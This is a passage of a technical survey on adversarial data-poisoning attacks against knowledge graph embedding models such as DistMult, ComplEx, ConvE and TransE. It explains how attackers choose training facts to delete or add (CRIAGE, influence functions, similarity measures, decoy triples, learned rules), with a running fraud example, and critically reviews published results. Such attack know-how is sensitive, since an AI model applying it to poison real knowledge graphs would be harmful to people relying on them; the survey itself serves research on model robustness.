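### What the CRIAGE additions achieved

Pezeshkpour and colleagues tested only attacks that add facts, against DistMult and ConvE on WN18 and YAGO3-10. CRIAGE-Add tries to lower the target's score, while CRIAGE-FT tries to raise the score of the false answer that the model ranked second. CRIAGE-Best picks whichever of the two has the larger estimated effect.

They attacked every test fact, then repeated the attack on 100 facts that the model ranked first by the narrowest margins. Each cell gives three Hits@1 percentages, measured on the clean graph, after random additions, and after CRIAGE-Best.

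| Model and graph | All test facts | 100 narrowest wins |
|---|---|---|
| DistMult, YAGO3-10 | 37.0 / 34.9 / 26.9 | 100 / 87.6 / 49.3 |
| DistMult, WN18 | 93.1 / 91.1 / 77.9 | 100 / 90.4 / 72.7 |
| ConvE, YAGO3-10 | 41.2 / 38.4 / 31.9 | 100 / 83.0 / 54.8 |
| ConvE, WN18 | 93.3 / 90.1 / 79.1 | 100 / 89.7 / 78.4 |

The paper's introduction reports reductions of up to 50.7% on YAGO3-10 and 27.3% on WN18. Both figures come from test facts that the model got right by a narrow margin, where a small disturbance can reverse the result. Across all test facts, the drop was 9 to 15 points, and random additions account for 2 to 3 of those points.

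In most of these tests, raising a false answer's score reduced Hits@1 more than lowering the true answer's score. Against ConvE on WN18, CRIAGE-Add, which lowers the true answer's score, reduced Hits@1 only to 87.6 on test facts where the true answer had ranked first by a small margin. Random additions reduced it almost as much. CRIAGE-FT, which raises a false answer's score, reduced it to 79.5. Pezeshkpour and colleagues suggest that a false answer's score is easier to change because the graph contains no evidence for that answer.

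In 2021, Bhardwaj and colleagues reran CRIAGE additions against DistMult and found them about as effective as random additions near the target. CRIAGE lowered the targets' MRR to 0.98 on WN18RR and 0.66 on FB15k-237, compared with 0.99 and 0.65 for random additions. They drew their targets at random from all the triples ranked first, so most would have had wider margins than the 2019 targets. They also trained with a softmax loss, for which CRIAGE wasn't designed. Either difference could explain much of the gap from the 2019 results. CRIAGE didn't run against ConvE because the Hessian had no inverse, although Pezeshkpour and colleagues had found it invertible in practice.

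### CRIAGE as explanation and error detection

CRIAGE can also show which facts a prediction depends on. For each relation in YAGO3-10, Pezeshkpour and colleagues found the most influential fact behind each prediction and looked for patterns that recurred in more than 90% of cases. Both DistMult and ConvE predicted that a person has a certain child from the facts that the person has a spouse and the spouse has that child. ConvE also predicted that something is in one place because it is in a neighbouring place, but this doesn't follow. For DistMult, CRIAGE recovered all four rules that the model's designers had extracted in 2015 with a technique that depends on DistMult's structure and so can't be used on ConvE.

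CRIAGE's explanations can only include facts that have the same tail entity as the target fact. If the target links Karl to Joe, they can't include a fact about where Karl lives or the reverse fact (Joe, affiliated_with, Karl), even if the model relied heavily on either one.

Error detection looks for the least influential facts instead of the most influential. A false fact probably disagrees with the facts around it, so deleting it should harm nearby predictions least. Pezeshkpour and colleagues picked 100 training facts, added one false fact with the same tail for each, and retrained DistMult. When the false fact had a random head but kept the relation, the least influential neighbour was the false one in 55% of cases, compared with 26% for picking the neighbour with the lowest score and about 20% for guessing. When the relation was random too, the rate was 42%. The test is easy because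 it assumes that each neighbourhood contains exactly one error and, judging by the rate for guessing, only about five facts.

### Measuring influence by similarity

*Adversarial Attacks on Knowledge Graph Embeddings via Instance Attribution Methods* (Bhardwaj et al., EMNLP 2021) uses measures from research on images and text. Instance attribution methods identify the training examples that most influenced a given prediction. They require only a model with a score and a loss, so they apply to TransE as well as to multiplicative models.

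The simplest method is instance similarity, which assumes that the model relied on training facts that it represents similarly to the target. Comparing two triples requires a feature vector for each. Bhardwaj and colleagues obtain this vector by stopping the scoring function before it combines its terms into a single number. For DistMult, the vector is the list of products hᵢrᵢtᵢ. For TransE, it is −(h + r − t), before the model takes the length.

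Feature vectors can be compared by dot product, Euclidean distance or cosine, which is the dot product divided by the lengths of both vectors. Suppose the target's feature vector is (2, 2) and the attacker can delete a fact with vector (4, 0) or one with vector (1, 1). The dot product rates (4, 0) as more similar to the target, while Euclidean distance and cosine both favor (1, 1).

| Candidate | Dot product with (2, 2) | Cosine | Distance from (2, 2) |
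|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0) | 8 | 0.71 | 2.83 |
| (1, 1) | 4 | 1.00 | 1.41 |

The dot product selects (4, 0) because that vector is long. Cosine and distance both select (1, 1), which points in exactly the same direction as the target. Hanawa and colleagues, in *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (2020), had found the same weakness in gradient-based measures, where the dot product kept selecting training examples with extremely large norms. Switching to cosine or distance improved their results.

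### Gradients and influence functions

Gradient similarity compares how two facts affect training. The gradient of the loss for (Karl, owns, Account42) shows how training on that fact would move every vector in the model. If the target's gradient points the same way, learning the ownership fact has also helped the model predict the target. Bhardwaj and colleagues again use the dot product, distance and cosine, this time to compare the gradients. For RESCAL, the benefit score of Zhang and colleagues is a dot product of this kind, restricted to one entity's vector.

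Comparing gradients ignores the fact that some vectors are harder to move than others. Influence functions, a technique from robust statistics, correct for this. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted them to modern machine learning. The influence of training fact x on target z is

influence(z, x) = g(z) · H⁻¹g(x)

where g is the gradient of the loss and H is the Hessian over all the model's parameters. Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, interpret a positive score as meaning that the model would be less confident of the prediction without the training example.

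The Hessian can change which fact ranks as most influential. Suppose the target's gradient is (1, 1) and two training facts have gradients (3, 0) and (0, 2). Their dot products with the target's gradient are 3 and 2, so the first fact seems more influential. But if the loss has curvature 10 along the first dimension and 1 along the second, other training facts constrain the model more strongly along the first. Dividing by these curvatures gives influences of 0.3 and 2, so an attacker would delete the second fact.

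The full Hessian is far too large to compute. A 200-dimensional model of WN18RR has about 8 million entity parameters, so its Hessian would have about 66 trillion entries. Instead of building it, Koh and Liang use only products of the Hessian and a vector, which take little compute. Bhardwaj and colleagues also use this approach, estimating H⁻¹g(z) once for each target with an algorithm called LiSSA. LiSSA starts from the target's gradient and repeatedly corrects the estimate, each time using a sample of the training data. Each candidate fact's influence then takes one dot product to compute.

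The loss of a KGE model isn't convex, so its Hessian may have negative curvature in some directions or no inverse. Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore add a constant, called a damping term, to the Hessian's diagonal, which makes every curvature positive. Damping also weakens the correction. If the constant is large compared with the curvatures, applying the inverse is roughly the same as dividing by that constant, and influence functions rank facts almost exactly as the gradient dot product does.

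### One deletion per target

Bhardwaj and colleagues tested these measures on DistMult, ComplEx, ConvE and TransE, using WN18RR and FB15k-237. They allowed the attacker one edit for each of 100 targets that the victim model had ranked first. For comparison, they ran the earlier methods on the same candidates.

The table gives the targets' MRR after the deletions on WN18RR. It was 1.00 before.

| How the attacker chose the deletion | DistMult | ComplEx | ConvE | TransE |
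|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random fact near the target | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Direct deletion (Zhang and colleagues) | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| CRIAGE | 0.73 | – | failed | – |
| Feature dot product | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| Feature distance | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.88 | 0.62 |
| Feature cosine | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.87 | 0.56 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.71 |
| Gradient distance | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.72 |
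| Gradient cosine | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| Influence function | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.71 |

Deleting one training fact chosen by cosine similarity cut DistMult's MRR from 1.00 to 0.25, while choosing by the dot product of the same feature vectors did no better than choosing at random. Deleting the fact chosen by CRIAGE cut MRR to 0.73. To rule out the loss function as the reason for CRIAGE's weaker result, Bhardwaj and colleagues repeated the comparison on a DistMult model trained with the logistic loss that CRIAGE assumes. MRR after deletion was then 0.67 with CRIAGE and 0.12 with cosine similarity.

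On TransE, the older direct deletion did slightly better than cosine, at 0.54 against 0.56. This is weak evidence because the only targets were the 15 WN18RR test triples that TransE ranked first. If a single target dropped from first place to second, the average would change by about 0.03, which is more than the difference between the two methods.

The gains were smaller on FB15k-237, where random edits already do considerable damage. The best deletions lowered MRR to between 0.53 and 0.62, about 0.1 lower than random deletions near the target did. Bhardwaj and colleagues attribute the smaller gains to the graph's density, since a prediction in a dense graph probably depends on a group of facts and still holds when any one of them is removed.

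A larger budget would help, but choosing a group of facts is harder than choosing one. Adding up their separate effects ignores cases where two facts duplicate each other, so that deleting either alone changes little but deleting both changes a lot. First-order estimates also assume that the model changes only slightly. In *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, Basu, You and Feizi (2019) warned that these estimates can be inaccurate for groups, and found that a second-order correction made them more accurate for linear models. Bhardwaj and colleagues left such methods for KGE models to future work.

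### Why the cheap measures do so well

Choosing deletions against DistMult for all the WN18RR targets took 0.07 seconds with cosine similarity, about 7 seconds with gradient dot product, and 4,752 seconds with influence functions, which need the equivalent of a pass through the training data for each target. The extra computation did not improve the attacks on DistMult or ComplEx. Bhardwaj and colleagues conclude that attackers don't need the Hessian, and that the success of such naive measures shows how vulnerable shallow models are.

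In 2019, Pezeshkpour and colleagues found the opposite on Nations, where leaving out the Hessian cut the correlation between the influence function's ranking of deletions and the true ranking from 0.99 to 0.12. On Kinship, the correlation fell only to 0.77. The two papers measured different things, since the 2019 paper compared whole rankings, while an attacker with one edit needs only the top of the ranking to be right. Nations is also extremely dense, with over 100 training facts for each of its 14 entities. And the 2019 comparison used the exact Hessian of a ten-dimensional model, while the 2021 attack used a sampled and damped approximation. The later result therefore shows only that this approximation isn't worth the extra computation, not that curvature doesn't matter.

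DistMult's symmetry may be another reason similarity works so well on WN18RR. A fact and its reverse have identical feature vectors, so if the target's reverse is in the training set, its cosine similarity to the target is 1 and its distance is 0, and both measures rank it first. The same holds for ComplEx when the relation's vector has no imaginary part. WN18RR still contains symmetric relations, such as the one between word senses with a common root. For targets with these relations, the attack probably deletes the same fact written backwards. Bhardwaj and colleagues don't break the DistMult results down by relation, so it is unclear how much of the drop to 0.25 comes from such pairs.

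The exception was ConvE on WN18RR, where deletions chosen by the feature-based measures left MRR between 0.84 and 0.88, no better than random deletions. Those chosen by the gradient measures and influence functions cut it to between 0.17 and 0.25. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that ConvE's feature vectors are less informative because they come from a deeper network.

Reversed facts may explain this too. ConvE's network treats head and tail differently, so a fact and its reverse have different feature vectors. But the loss for each triple in this experiment covered predicting both the tail and the head, each from the rest of the triple. If both predictions go through the same network, a fact and its reverse have the same loss and gradient, so the reverse would score high on gradient similarity but not on feature similarity. The exception disappeared on FB15k-237, which has fewer symmetric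 relations. Feature distance gave the strongest attack on ConvE there, at 0.53, compared with 0.58 for influence functions.

### Gradient Rollback

During training, Gradient Rollback, the method of Lawrence and colleagues, keeps a running total of the changes each training fact makes to the model's vectors. To estimate the influence of (Karl, owns, Account42) on the target after training, it subtracts that fact's total from the vectors of Karl, affiliated_with and Joe, recomputes the target's probability, and takes the fall in probability as the estimate.

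The record needs three vectors per training fact, or about 82 million numbers for a 100-dimensional model of FB15k-237. Lawrence and colleagues prove that the estimate's expected error is below a known limit on how much removing one example can change a model trained by stochastic gradient descent. This guarantee is weaker than it sounds because the true effect of removing a fact is also within this limit, so an estimate of zero for every fact would have an almost equally good guarantee.

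Gradient Rollback was tested by deleting the facts it selected and retraining DistMult and ComplEx from scratch with the same random seed. On the Nations graph, deleting the top fact lowered the probability of DistMult's prediction in 93% of cases, compared with 54% for a random neighbouring fact. On the same graph, using a version of DistMult that CRIAGE could handle, deleting the one fact chosen by Gradient Rollback changed the top prediction in 27% of cases, compared with 16% for the one chosen by CRIAGE.

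As an attack in the 2021 comparison, Gradient Rollback performed like random deletion. It left DistMult's MRR at 0.95 on WN18RR, and at 0.68 on FB15k-237, the same as deleting facts from anywhere in the graph. Bhardwaj and colleagues offer two explanations. The first, that the method sums a fact's gradients over training without taking the target into account, doesn't match the published method, which rescores the target after each subtraction. The second, that the method needs a batch size of 1, is more convincing because Lawrence and colleagues did use batches of one to obtain exact values. When a model updates its vectors after a batch of many facts, it is hard to tell which fact caused which part of the change.

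The original Gradient Rollback results also pointed to this failure. On FB15k-237, deleting the single fact that the method ranked highest changed DistMult's top prediction in 38% of cases, compared with 35% for deleting a random neighbour. For ComplEx, deleting the top-ranked fact changed the prediction less often than deleting a random neighbour did (65% against 69%). Deleting the top-ranked fact did lower the probability of DistMult's prediction more often (77% against 59%), but an attacker needs the target to drop in rank. On the tiny Nations graph, deleting the top-ranked fact changed DistMult's top prediction in 38% of cases, compared with 18% for a random neighbour.

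### From an influential fact to a false one

Instance attribution ranks facts that are already in the graph, so it can't propose additions directly. Bhardwaj and colleagues take the most influential fact, keep the entity it shares with the target, and replace the other with the most dissimilar entity in the graph. They measure dissimilarity by cosine for multiplicative models and by distance for TransE. If the model predicts Karl's link to Joe mainly from (Karl, owns, Account42), the attacker might add (Karl, owns, Titanic). Training on the new fact pulls Karl's vector away from the position that fits the real one, which should weaken the real fact's influence. The attacker only has to compare entity vectors, not search millions of triples.

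These additions did far less damage than deletions because the influential fact remains in the graph and can offset the effect of the false one. On WN18RR, the best additions lowered MRR to 0.89 for DistMult, 0.86 for ComplEx and 0.88 for ConvE, while random additions near the target left it at 0.97 or above. On FB15k-237, the best additions left MRR only 0.03 to 0.06 lower than random ones near the target did, a difference that retraining could produce.

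Against TransE on WN18RR, no measure beat random additions near the target. Random additions lowered MRR to 0.76, while the best chosen additions, based on influence functions, lowered it to 0.77. Bhardwaj and colleagues attribute this to the kind of fact that TransE predicts well. All 15 targets used hierarchical relations, such as has_part, and for 13 of them the most influential fact had the same relation as the target. If the target is (engine, has_part, piston) and the model relies on (car, has_part, engine), deleting the car fact removes the engine from its place in the hierarchy. Replacing the car with a dissimilar entity creates a false fact, such as (orchestra, has_part, engine), but still puts the engine one level below something else and one level above its parts. TransE can use the false fact much as it used the true one, so the addition may support the prediction it was supposed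 to damage.

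## Raising false answers through symmetry, inversion and composition

Additions based on instance attribution are meant to weaken support for the true answer. But a target also drops in rank when another candidate's score rises above its own. Bhardwaj and colleagues presented an attack based on this idea at the 2021 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics.

They call the false answer a decoy triple. If the target is (Karl, works_with, Joe), one possible decoy is (Karl, works_with, Alice), and the attack succeeds when Alice outranks Joe. Adding the decoy itself wouldn't work because of filtered ranking, so the attacker adds other facts from which the model should infer it.

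### The patterns as rules

The attack uses three patterns, each a rule with premises and a conclusion. The decoy is the conclusion, and the attacker adds the premises. The examples below come from Bhardwaj's thesis.

| Pattern | Rule | Facts that support (Karl, works_with, Alice) |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetry | (x, r, y) ⇒ (y, r, x) | (Alice, works_with, Karl) |
| Inversion | (x, r′, y) ⇒ (y, r, x) | (Alice, has_employee, Karl) |
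| Composition | (x, r₁, z) and (z, r₂, y) ⇒ (x, r, y) | (Karl, deposits, Acc_clean) and (Acc_clean, owned_by, Alice) |

The survey *Resilience in Knowledge Graph Embeddings* calls the added triples decoys, but in the original paper the attacker never adds the decoy to the graph. Composition looks like the easiest pattern for a real fraudster to use, since Karl only has to pay money into Alice's account.

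The attacker picks two decoys per target, one to replace the tail and one to replace the head. Symmetry and inversion need one added triple for each decoy, or two per target, while composition needs two for each decoy, or four per target.

### Finding the relations

Symmetry reuses the target's own relation. For inversion and composition, Bhardwaj and colleagues look for suitable relations by comparing the trained relation vectors. In multiplicative models, they treat h times r as roughly equal to t. Multiplying by r and then by its inverse r′ should therefore lead back to the starting entity, so r times r′ should be close to a vector of ones. In TransE, adding r and then r′ should lead back to the starting entity, so r + r′ should be close to zero.

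For composition, the attacker multiplies every pair of relation vectors (or adds them, in TransE) and picks the pair whose result is closest to r. FB15k-237 has 56,169 (237²) such pairs, but the attacker only has to combine them once for all targets. Later attacks mine rules from the graph instead.

This search always returns a relation, even if the graph has no inverse. On WN18RR, the attack on ComplEx treated derivationally_related_form, which links words with a common root, as the inverse of hypernym ("is a kind of").

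The rule for multiplicative models is also doubtful. DistMult's score is the same in both directions, so two inverse relations should end up with nearly the same vector. Sun, Deng and colleagues (2019) point out in *RotatE*, which introduces a model that represents relations as rotations, that inverse relations in ComplEx should be complex conjugates. Multiplying either pair gives a vector of ones only if every entry of r has absolute value 1.

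### Choosing the decoy

Bhardwaj and colleagues try three ways of choosing the decoy. The simplest is to pick the candidate that ranks just below the target, because its score needs to rise only a little. Another is to pick the entity whose vector has the greatest cosine distance from that of the entity it replaces.

The third uses fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. The logistic function turns each triple's score into a truth value between 0 and 1. For a rule with premise p and conclusion q, the "soft truth score" is

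1 − p(1 − q)

The attacker picks the decoy with the lowest score. If the premise (Alice, works_with, Karl) has a value of 0.9 and the conclusion (Karl, works_with, Alice) has a value of 0.2, the score is 1 − 0.9 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.28. Because the premise has a high value and the conclusion a low one, Bhardwaj and colleagues expect that adding the premise will raise the conclusion's value.

This reasoning doesn't work for symmetry in DistMult, which always gives the premise and conclusion the same value, so no entity can violate the rule. The formula becomes 1 − p + p², which is lowest at p = 0.5, so the attacker gets the entity whose probability is closest to one half.

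Cosine distance suits DistMult better. Training on the added fact (t′, r, h), where t′ is the decoy's tail, moves the head's vector in the direction of r times t′. This changes the target's score in proportion to Σ rᵢ² tᵢ t′ᵢ, summed over dimensions i. If t′ points away from the target's tail t, the sum is usually negative, so the addition lowers the target's score as well as raising the decoy's. A decoy ranked just below the target probably has a similar tail vector, so the addition may raise both scores.

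### Choosing the intermediate entity

Composition also needs an entity to link the two added facts, such as Acc_clean. If the premises have truth values p₁ and p₂, the soft truth score is

1 − p₁p₂(1 − q)

Bhardwaj and colleagues choose the intermediate entity with the highest score because they take it to satisfy the rule for the decoy. But the decoy is already fixed at this step, so q is constant and the score is highest when p₁p₂ is lowest, since this logic counts a rule with a false premise as true. If q is 0.1, an entity with premises at 0.5 and 0.8 scores 0.64, while one with both premises at 0.1 scores 0.99 and is chosen instead.

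The formula therefore selects the links that the model scores as least plausible. Such links may still make a good attack, because training on a fact that fits badly moves the vectors further, but the paper gives a different reason.

The selected facts can be strange. To target (Mila Kunis, gender, Female) on FB15k-237, one version of the attack linked Kunis to Autism by a relation for film roles, and Autism to Male by a relation for the city of an organisation's headquarters.

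### Results on the two cleaned graphs

Bhardwaj and colleagues attacked DistMult, ComplEx, ConvE and TransE only by adding triples. They targeted every test triple that the clean model ranked in the top ten, between 1,195 and 1,369 triples on WN18RR and between 3,342 and 5,359 on FB15k-237.

The table gives the targets' MRR. For each pattern, it shows the result from whichever of the three ways of choosing a decoy gave the lowest MRR, even where all three raised it.

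| Model and graph | Clean | Random, near target | Direct addition (Zhang and colleagues) | Symmetry | Inversion | Composition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistMult, WN18RR | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| ComplEx, WN18RR | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| ConvE, WN18RR | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| TransE, WN18RR | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.53 |
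| DistMult, FB15k-237 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| ComplEx, FB15k-237 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| ConvE, FB15k-237 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| TransE, FB15k-237 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.63 |

Symmetry attacks did by far the most damage to the three multiplicative models on WN18RR. The paper claims that the new attacks beat the earlier ones in every case, but two of the eight comparisons are ties to two decimal places. Taking the best of three variants also gives the new attacks an advantage.

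Bhardwaj and colleagues attacked all the targets together, so the total budget is larger than two additions per target might suggest. For DistMult on WN18RR, the symmetry attack adds as many as 2,630 facts to a training set of 86,835, or about 3%. Additions meant for one target can affect others, so the results don't show what two facts about Karl would do on their own.

Most of the drop in MRR probably comes from small changes in rank. If only the decoy's score changes, the target can fall by at most one place. The soft-truth symmetry attack on ConvE cut Hits@1 on WN18RR from 0.89 to 0.28 and MRR to 0.61. Targets not ranked first therefore had an average reciprocal rank of (0.61 − 0.28)/(1 − 0.28), or about 0.46, close to the 0.5 for second place. A bank that checked the top ten candidates for Karl would probably still see Joe.

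A few targets fell much further in the ranking. Bhardwaj reports that the largest drops for ComplEx on WN18RR ranged from about 13,000 to over 40,000 places, depending on how the attacker chose the decoy.

Her thesis also compares these attacks with additions based on instance attribution, at two additions per target. Against ComplEx on WN18RR, the best attribution-based additions lowered MRR to 0.75, compared with 0.56 for symmetry. On FB15k-237, the figures were 0.54 and 0.51. She suggests as one explanation that the decoy attacks exploit the ranking protocol, since they are designed to change the target's rank, which the experiment measures, while the attribution attacks are designed to change its score.

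### Why the reversed fact is almost the decoy

DistMult's symmetry means that the decoy and the reversed fact always have the same score:

f(h, r, t′) = Σ hᵢ rᵢ t′ᵢ = Σ t′ᵢ rᵢ hᵢ = f(t′, r, h)

If Karl is (1, 2), works_with is (3, 1) and Alice is (2, −1), then (Alice, works_with, Karl) and (Karl, works_with, Alice) both score 6 − 2 = 4. As positive training examples, they also have the same loss and gradient. Adding the reversed fact therefore raises the decoy's score exactly as adding the decoy would. Training differs only in which false triples the program generates around the new fact.

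The rules of the attack forbid adding the decoy only because the filter would then remove Alice from the list. The filter compares triples as written, so it does not match the reversed version, and Alice stays in. In effect, the symmetry attack on DistMult trains the model on a wrong answer and then measures whether that answer ranks higher. The fall from 0.90 to 0.57 shows a real weakness, since anyone who can add a reversed fact can exploit it, but it isn't evidence that DistMult learned symmetry from the graph and applied it to Alice.

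Ordinary tests rarely expose this flaw. *Knowledge Graph Completion via Complex Tensor Factorization* (2017) points out that test sets contain only true facts, so they never include the false reverse of a one-way relation. Sun and colleagues give the example of (Obama, nationality, USA) and (USA, nationality, Obama), which DistMult scores equally. The equal scores seldom matter in Freebase data because a country is never the head of a nationality query.

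Bhardwaj and colleagues explain the results for both ComplEx and ConvE by saying that these models give a triple and its reverse equal or similar scores. This is partly right for ComplEx, because reversing a triple keeps the part of the score that comes from the real part of the relation's embedding and flips the sign of the rest.

Many of the WN18RR targets probably have symmetric relations, for which the part that flips should be small. *Predicting Semantic Relations using Global Graph Properties* (2018) counts four symmetric relations among the graph's eleven, and models rank their facts very well. *ExpressivE* (2022) reports that RotatE has an MRR of 0.943 on derivationally_related_form but only 0.162 on hypernym. Selecting targets from the top ten therefore favours symmetric relations. If the training graph also contains (Joe, works_with, Karl), Joe and Alice have the same direct support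 in DistMult, and nearly the same in ComplEx. This may be why so many targets fell only to second place.

The attack can also work on relations that aren't symmetric. To lower the rank of (Stanley Kubrick, religion, Judaism) in ComplEx, the attacker added (Agnosticism, religion, Stanley Kubrick), and the target fell by 596 places. The added fact makes no sense, but training on it still raises the part of the score that it shares with its reverse, (Stanley Kubrick, religion, Agnosticism).

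ConvE's scoring function isn't symmetric, so the training setup is a more likely explanation, as it was for the deletions chosen by gradient similarity. Many implementations give each relation a second vector, called a reciprocal relation, for predicting heads. Bhardwaj and colleagues trained without reciprocal relations, so the reversed fact probably gives ConvE the same two training examples as the decoy. Training ConvE with reciprocal relations would test this, because the reversed fact would then no longer train the decoy directly.

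In TransE, adding the reversed fact can make the decoy less plausible. If Karl is at (0, 0) and works_with is the shift (1, 0), the decoy fits best with Alice at (1, 0), but the added fact fits best with her at (−1, 0). Bhardwaj and colleagues attribute the damage to the added fact moving Karl's own vector. The direct attack of 2019 uses the same mechanism, and both attacks lowered TransE's MRR on WN18RR to 0.24.

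### Inversion with and without inverse relations

On the cleaned graphs, inversion did little more damage than random additions near the target. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest this is because these graphs have no inverse relations. In *A Comprehensive Study on Knowledge Graph Embedding over Relational Patterns*, Jin, Yao and colleagues (2023) mined rules from the training data and found no inverse rules in WN18RR, but at their main confidence threshold, 11 of the 237 relations in FB15k-237 still had one. The explanation therefore holds for WN18RR and is roughly right for FB15k-237.

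Bhardwaj and colleagues repeated the attacks on WN18, which keeps its inverse relations. Inversion lowered ComplEx's MRR from 0.99 to 0.84. The best symmetry attack lowered it to 0.89, and random additions near the target left it at 0.99. They conclude that ComplEx is most sensitive to inversion when the graph contains inverse relations.

Against DistMult on WN18, however, inversion lowered MRR only from 0.82 to 0.79, about the same as random additions, while symmetry lowered it to 0.50. The true inverse should have nearly the same vector as the target's relation, so inversion should have worked about as well as symmetry if the search had found it. The search probably returned the wrong relation, so the weak result may reflect the search rule more than what DistMult learned.

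### Additions that helped TransE

All three composition attacks raised TransE's MRR on WN18RR from 0.36 to between 0.53 and 0.57. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that TransE is sensitive to composition, so adding chains to a graph that has none improves predictions for all triples, including the targets. As evidence, they show that the decoys' ranks also improved.

Researchers disagree about whether WN18RR contains composition patterns. Sun and colleagues list composition among the graph's main patterns, but Jin and colleagues found no two-step chains at their main threshold and found them for only one relation at looser thresholds. Jin and colleagues' results support Bhardwaj's group on this point.

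Sensitivity to composition doesn't obviously explain two other results. The soft-truth symmetry attack, which adds single facts rather than chains, also raised TransE's MRR to 0.57, and on WN18 it raised MRR from 0.65 to 0.74.

The Hits@1 results suggest another possibility. On the clean WN18RR graph, TransE ranked only 3% of its targets first, even though it ranked them all in the top ten. After the soft-truth symmetry attack, it ranked 36% first. With a symmetric relation's vector close to zero, Karl himself fits best as his own colleague. The filter keeps him in the list because (Karl, works_with, Karl) isn't in the graph, so Joe can come no higher than second.

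Two earlier results fit this account. The 15 WN18RR test triples that TransE ranked first in the instance-attribution experiments all had hierarchical relations. In *Complex Embeddings for Simple Link Prediction* (2016), TransE had an MRR of 0.384 on derivationally_related_form in WN18, compared with 0.940 for DistMult. If the added facts made the relation's vector longer, Karl would stop being the best match for himself and Joe could move up to first. Bhardwaj and colleagues didn't test this, but they could by removing the query's own entity from the candidates and ranking the targets again.

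### Does a successful attack show what a model has learned?

Bhardwaj and colleagues argue that their attacks also help explain KGE models, because a model that relies on a pattern should be vulnerable to attacks that exploit it. But a successful attack doesn't prove that the model relies on the pattern. Symmetry works against DistMult because of its scoring formula, whatever the training data contain, and it may work against ConvE because of how the researchers trained it. An attack can also fail against a model that captures the pattern well. TransE represents composition exactly, but the composition attacks raised its targets as well as its decoys.

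They acknowledge part of this difficulty, noting that nobody had formally measured which patterns the benchmark graphs contain. Later measurements by Jin and colleagues show that a model's formula is also a poor guide to its accuracy. On the symmetric relations of FB15k-237, TransE had an MRR of 0.282, ahead of DistMult at 0.264 and ComplEx at 0.174, although only DistMult and ComplEx can represent symmetry properly. On the symmetric relations of WN18RR, however, TransE did much worse than the other models.

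Splitting the attack results by relation would better show whether ComplEx had learned which relations are symmetric. If it had, a reversed fact should raise the decoy much more for works_with than for hypernym. Bhardwaj's thesis gives examples of both kinds of relation but no averages for each relation.

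## Choosing facts by learned logical rules

The symmetry, inversion and composition attacks use patterns the attacker fixes in advance, and they mostly search the victim model's vectors for relations that fit. Two later attacks learn the patterns from the training graph, without using the victim model. Betz, Meilicke and Stuckenschmidt (2022), in *Adversarial Explanations for Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, use learned rules to suppress one chosen prediction. Zhao and colleagues use them in an untargeted attack, to lower accuracy over all test triples.

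### Grounding and confidence

A learned rule has premises and a conclusion, which the rule-learning papers call its body and head. For example:

(X, owns, Z) and (Z, pays, Y) ⇒ (X, affiliated_with, Y)

Under this rule, a person is affiliated with anyone their account pays. A grounding replaces the variables X, Y and Z with entities so that both premises are facts in the graph. Suppose the rule has four groundings in the graph.

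| X | Z | Y | Is (X, affiliated_with, Y) in the graph? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Account7 | Joe | Yes |
| Bob | Account9 | Joe | Yes |
| Eve | Account3 | Max | Yes |
| Karl | Account42 | Joe | No |

The rule's confidence is the share of its predictions that the graph confirms, here 3/4, or 0.75.

The rule's one counted error is Karl's link to Joe, which is true but absent from the training graph. A target triple therefore counts against the rule that predicts it. *Post-Pruning vs. Early Stopping* (Eiter, Soldà and Xia, 2026) explains that standard confidence has this problem under the open-world assumption. The rule learner AMIE uses an alternative measure, which counts a prediction as wrong only if the graph already lists another tail for the same head and relation. Karl has no recorded affiliations, so the rule's confidence under this measure is 3/3, or 1. Betz and colleagues use standard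 confidence.

### How AnyBURL finds the fact behind a prediction

*Reinforced Anytime Bottom Up Rule Learning for Knowledge Graph Completion* (Meilicke, Chekol and colleagues, 2020) describes AnyBURL, which finds rules by walking through the graph at random. Starting from the fact that Ed speaks Dutch, it might find that Ed lives in the Netherlands and that Dutch is a language of the Netherlands. It then replaces the entities with variables to get the rule that people speak the language of the country they live in.

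AnyBURL can also learn rules that name specific entities, such as the rule that anyone who lives in France speaks French. Such rules are useful when the graph doesn't record a country's languages. *Knowledge Graph Embeddings in the Biomedical Domain* (2023) gives the example of a rule that a drug linked to tachycardia is also linked to hypotension. The rule was right in 150 of 238 cases, a confidence of 63%.

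Betz and colleagues run AnyBURL for 100 seconds and keep only rules with one premise or a chain of two, because earlier work from their group suggested that KGE models may not represent longer paths well. For each target, the attack collects every rule that yields the target from facts in the graph and picks the one with the highest confidence. The facts that satisfy its premises are the explanation, and the attacker deletes one of them, choosing at random if there are two. For Karl and Joe, the attacker deletes either (Karl, owns, Account42) or (Account42, pays, Joe). Every premise in rules this short contains an entity from the target, so the deleted fact is always in the target's neighbourhood.

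The paper gives three examples, the first two from FB15k-237 and the last from WN18RR.

| Target | Facts that support it | Confidence of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| (Sawashiro, nationality, Japan) | (Sawashiro, born, Tokyo) and (Tokyo, located, Japan) | 0.76 |
| (Cheese, nutrient, Carbohydrate) | (Milk, nutrient, Carbohydrate) | 0.86 |
| (breakable, relatedForm, break) | (break, relatedForm, breakable) | 0.92 |

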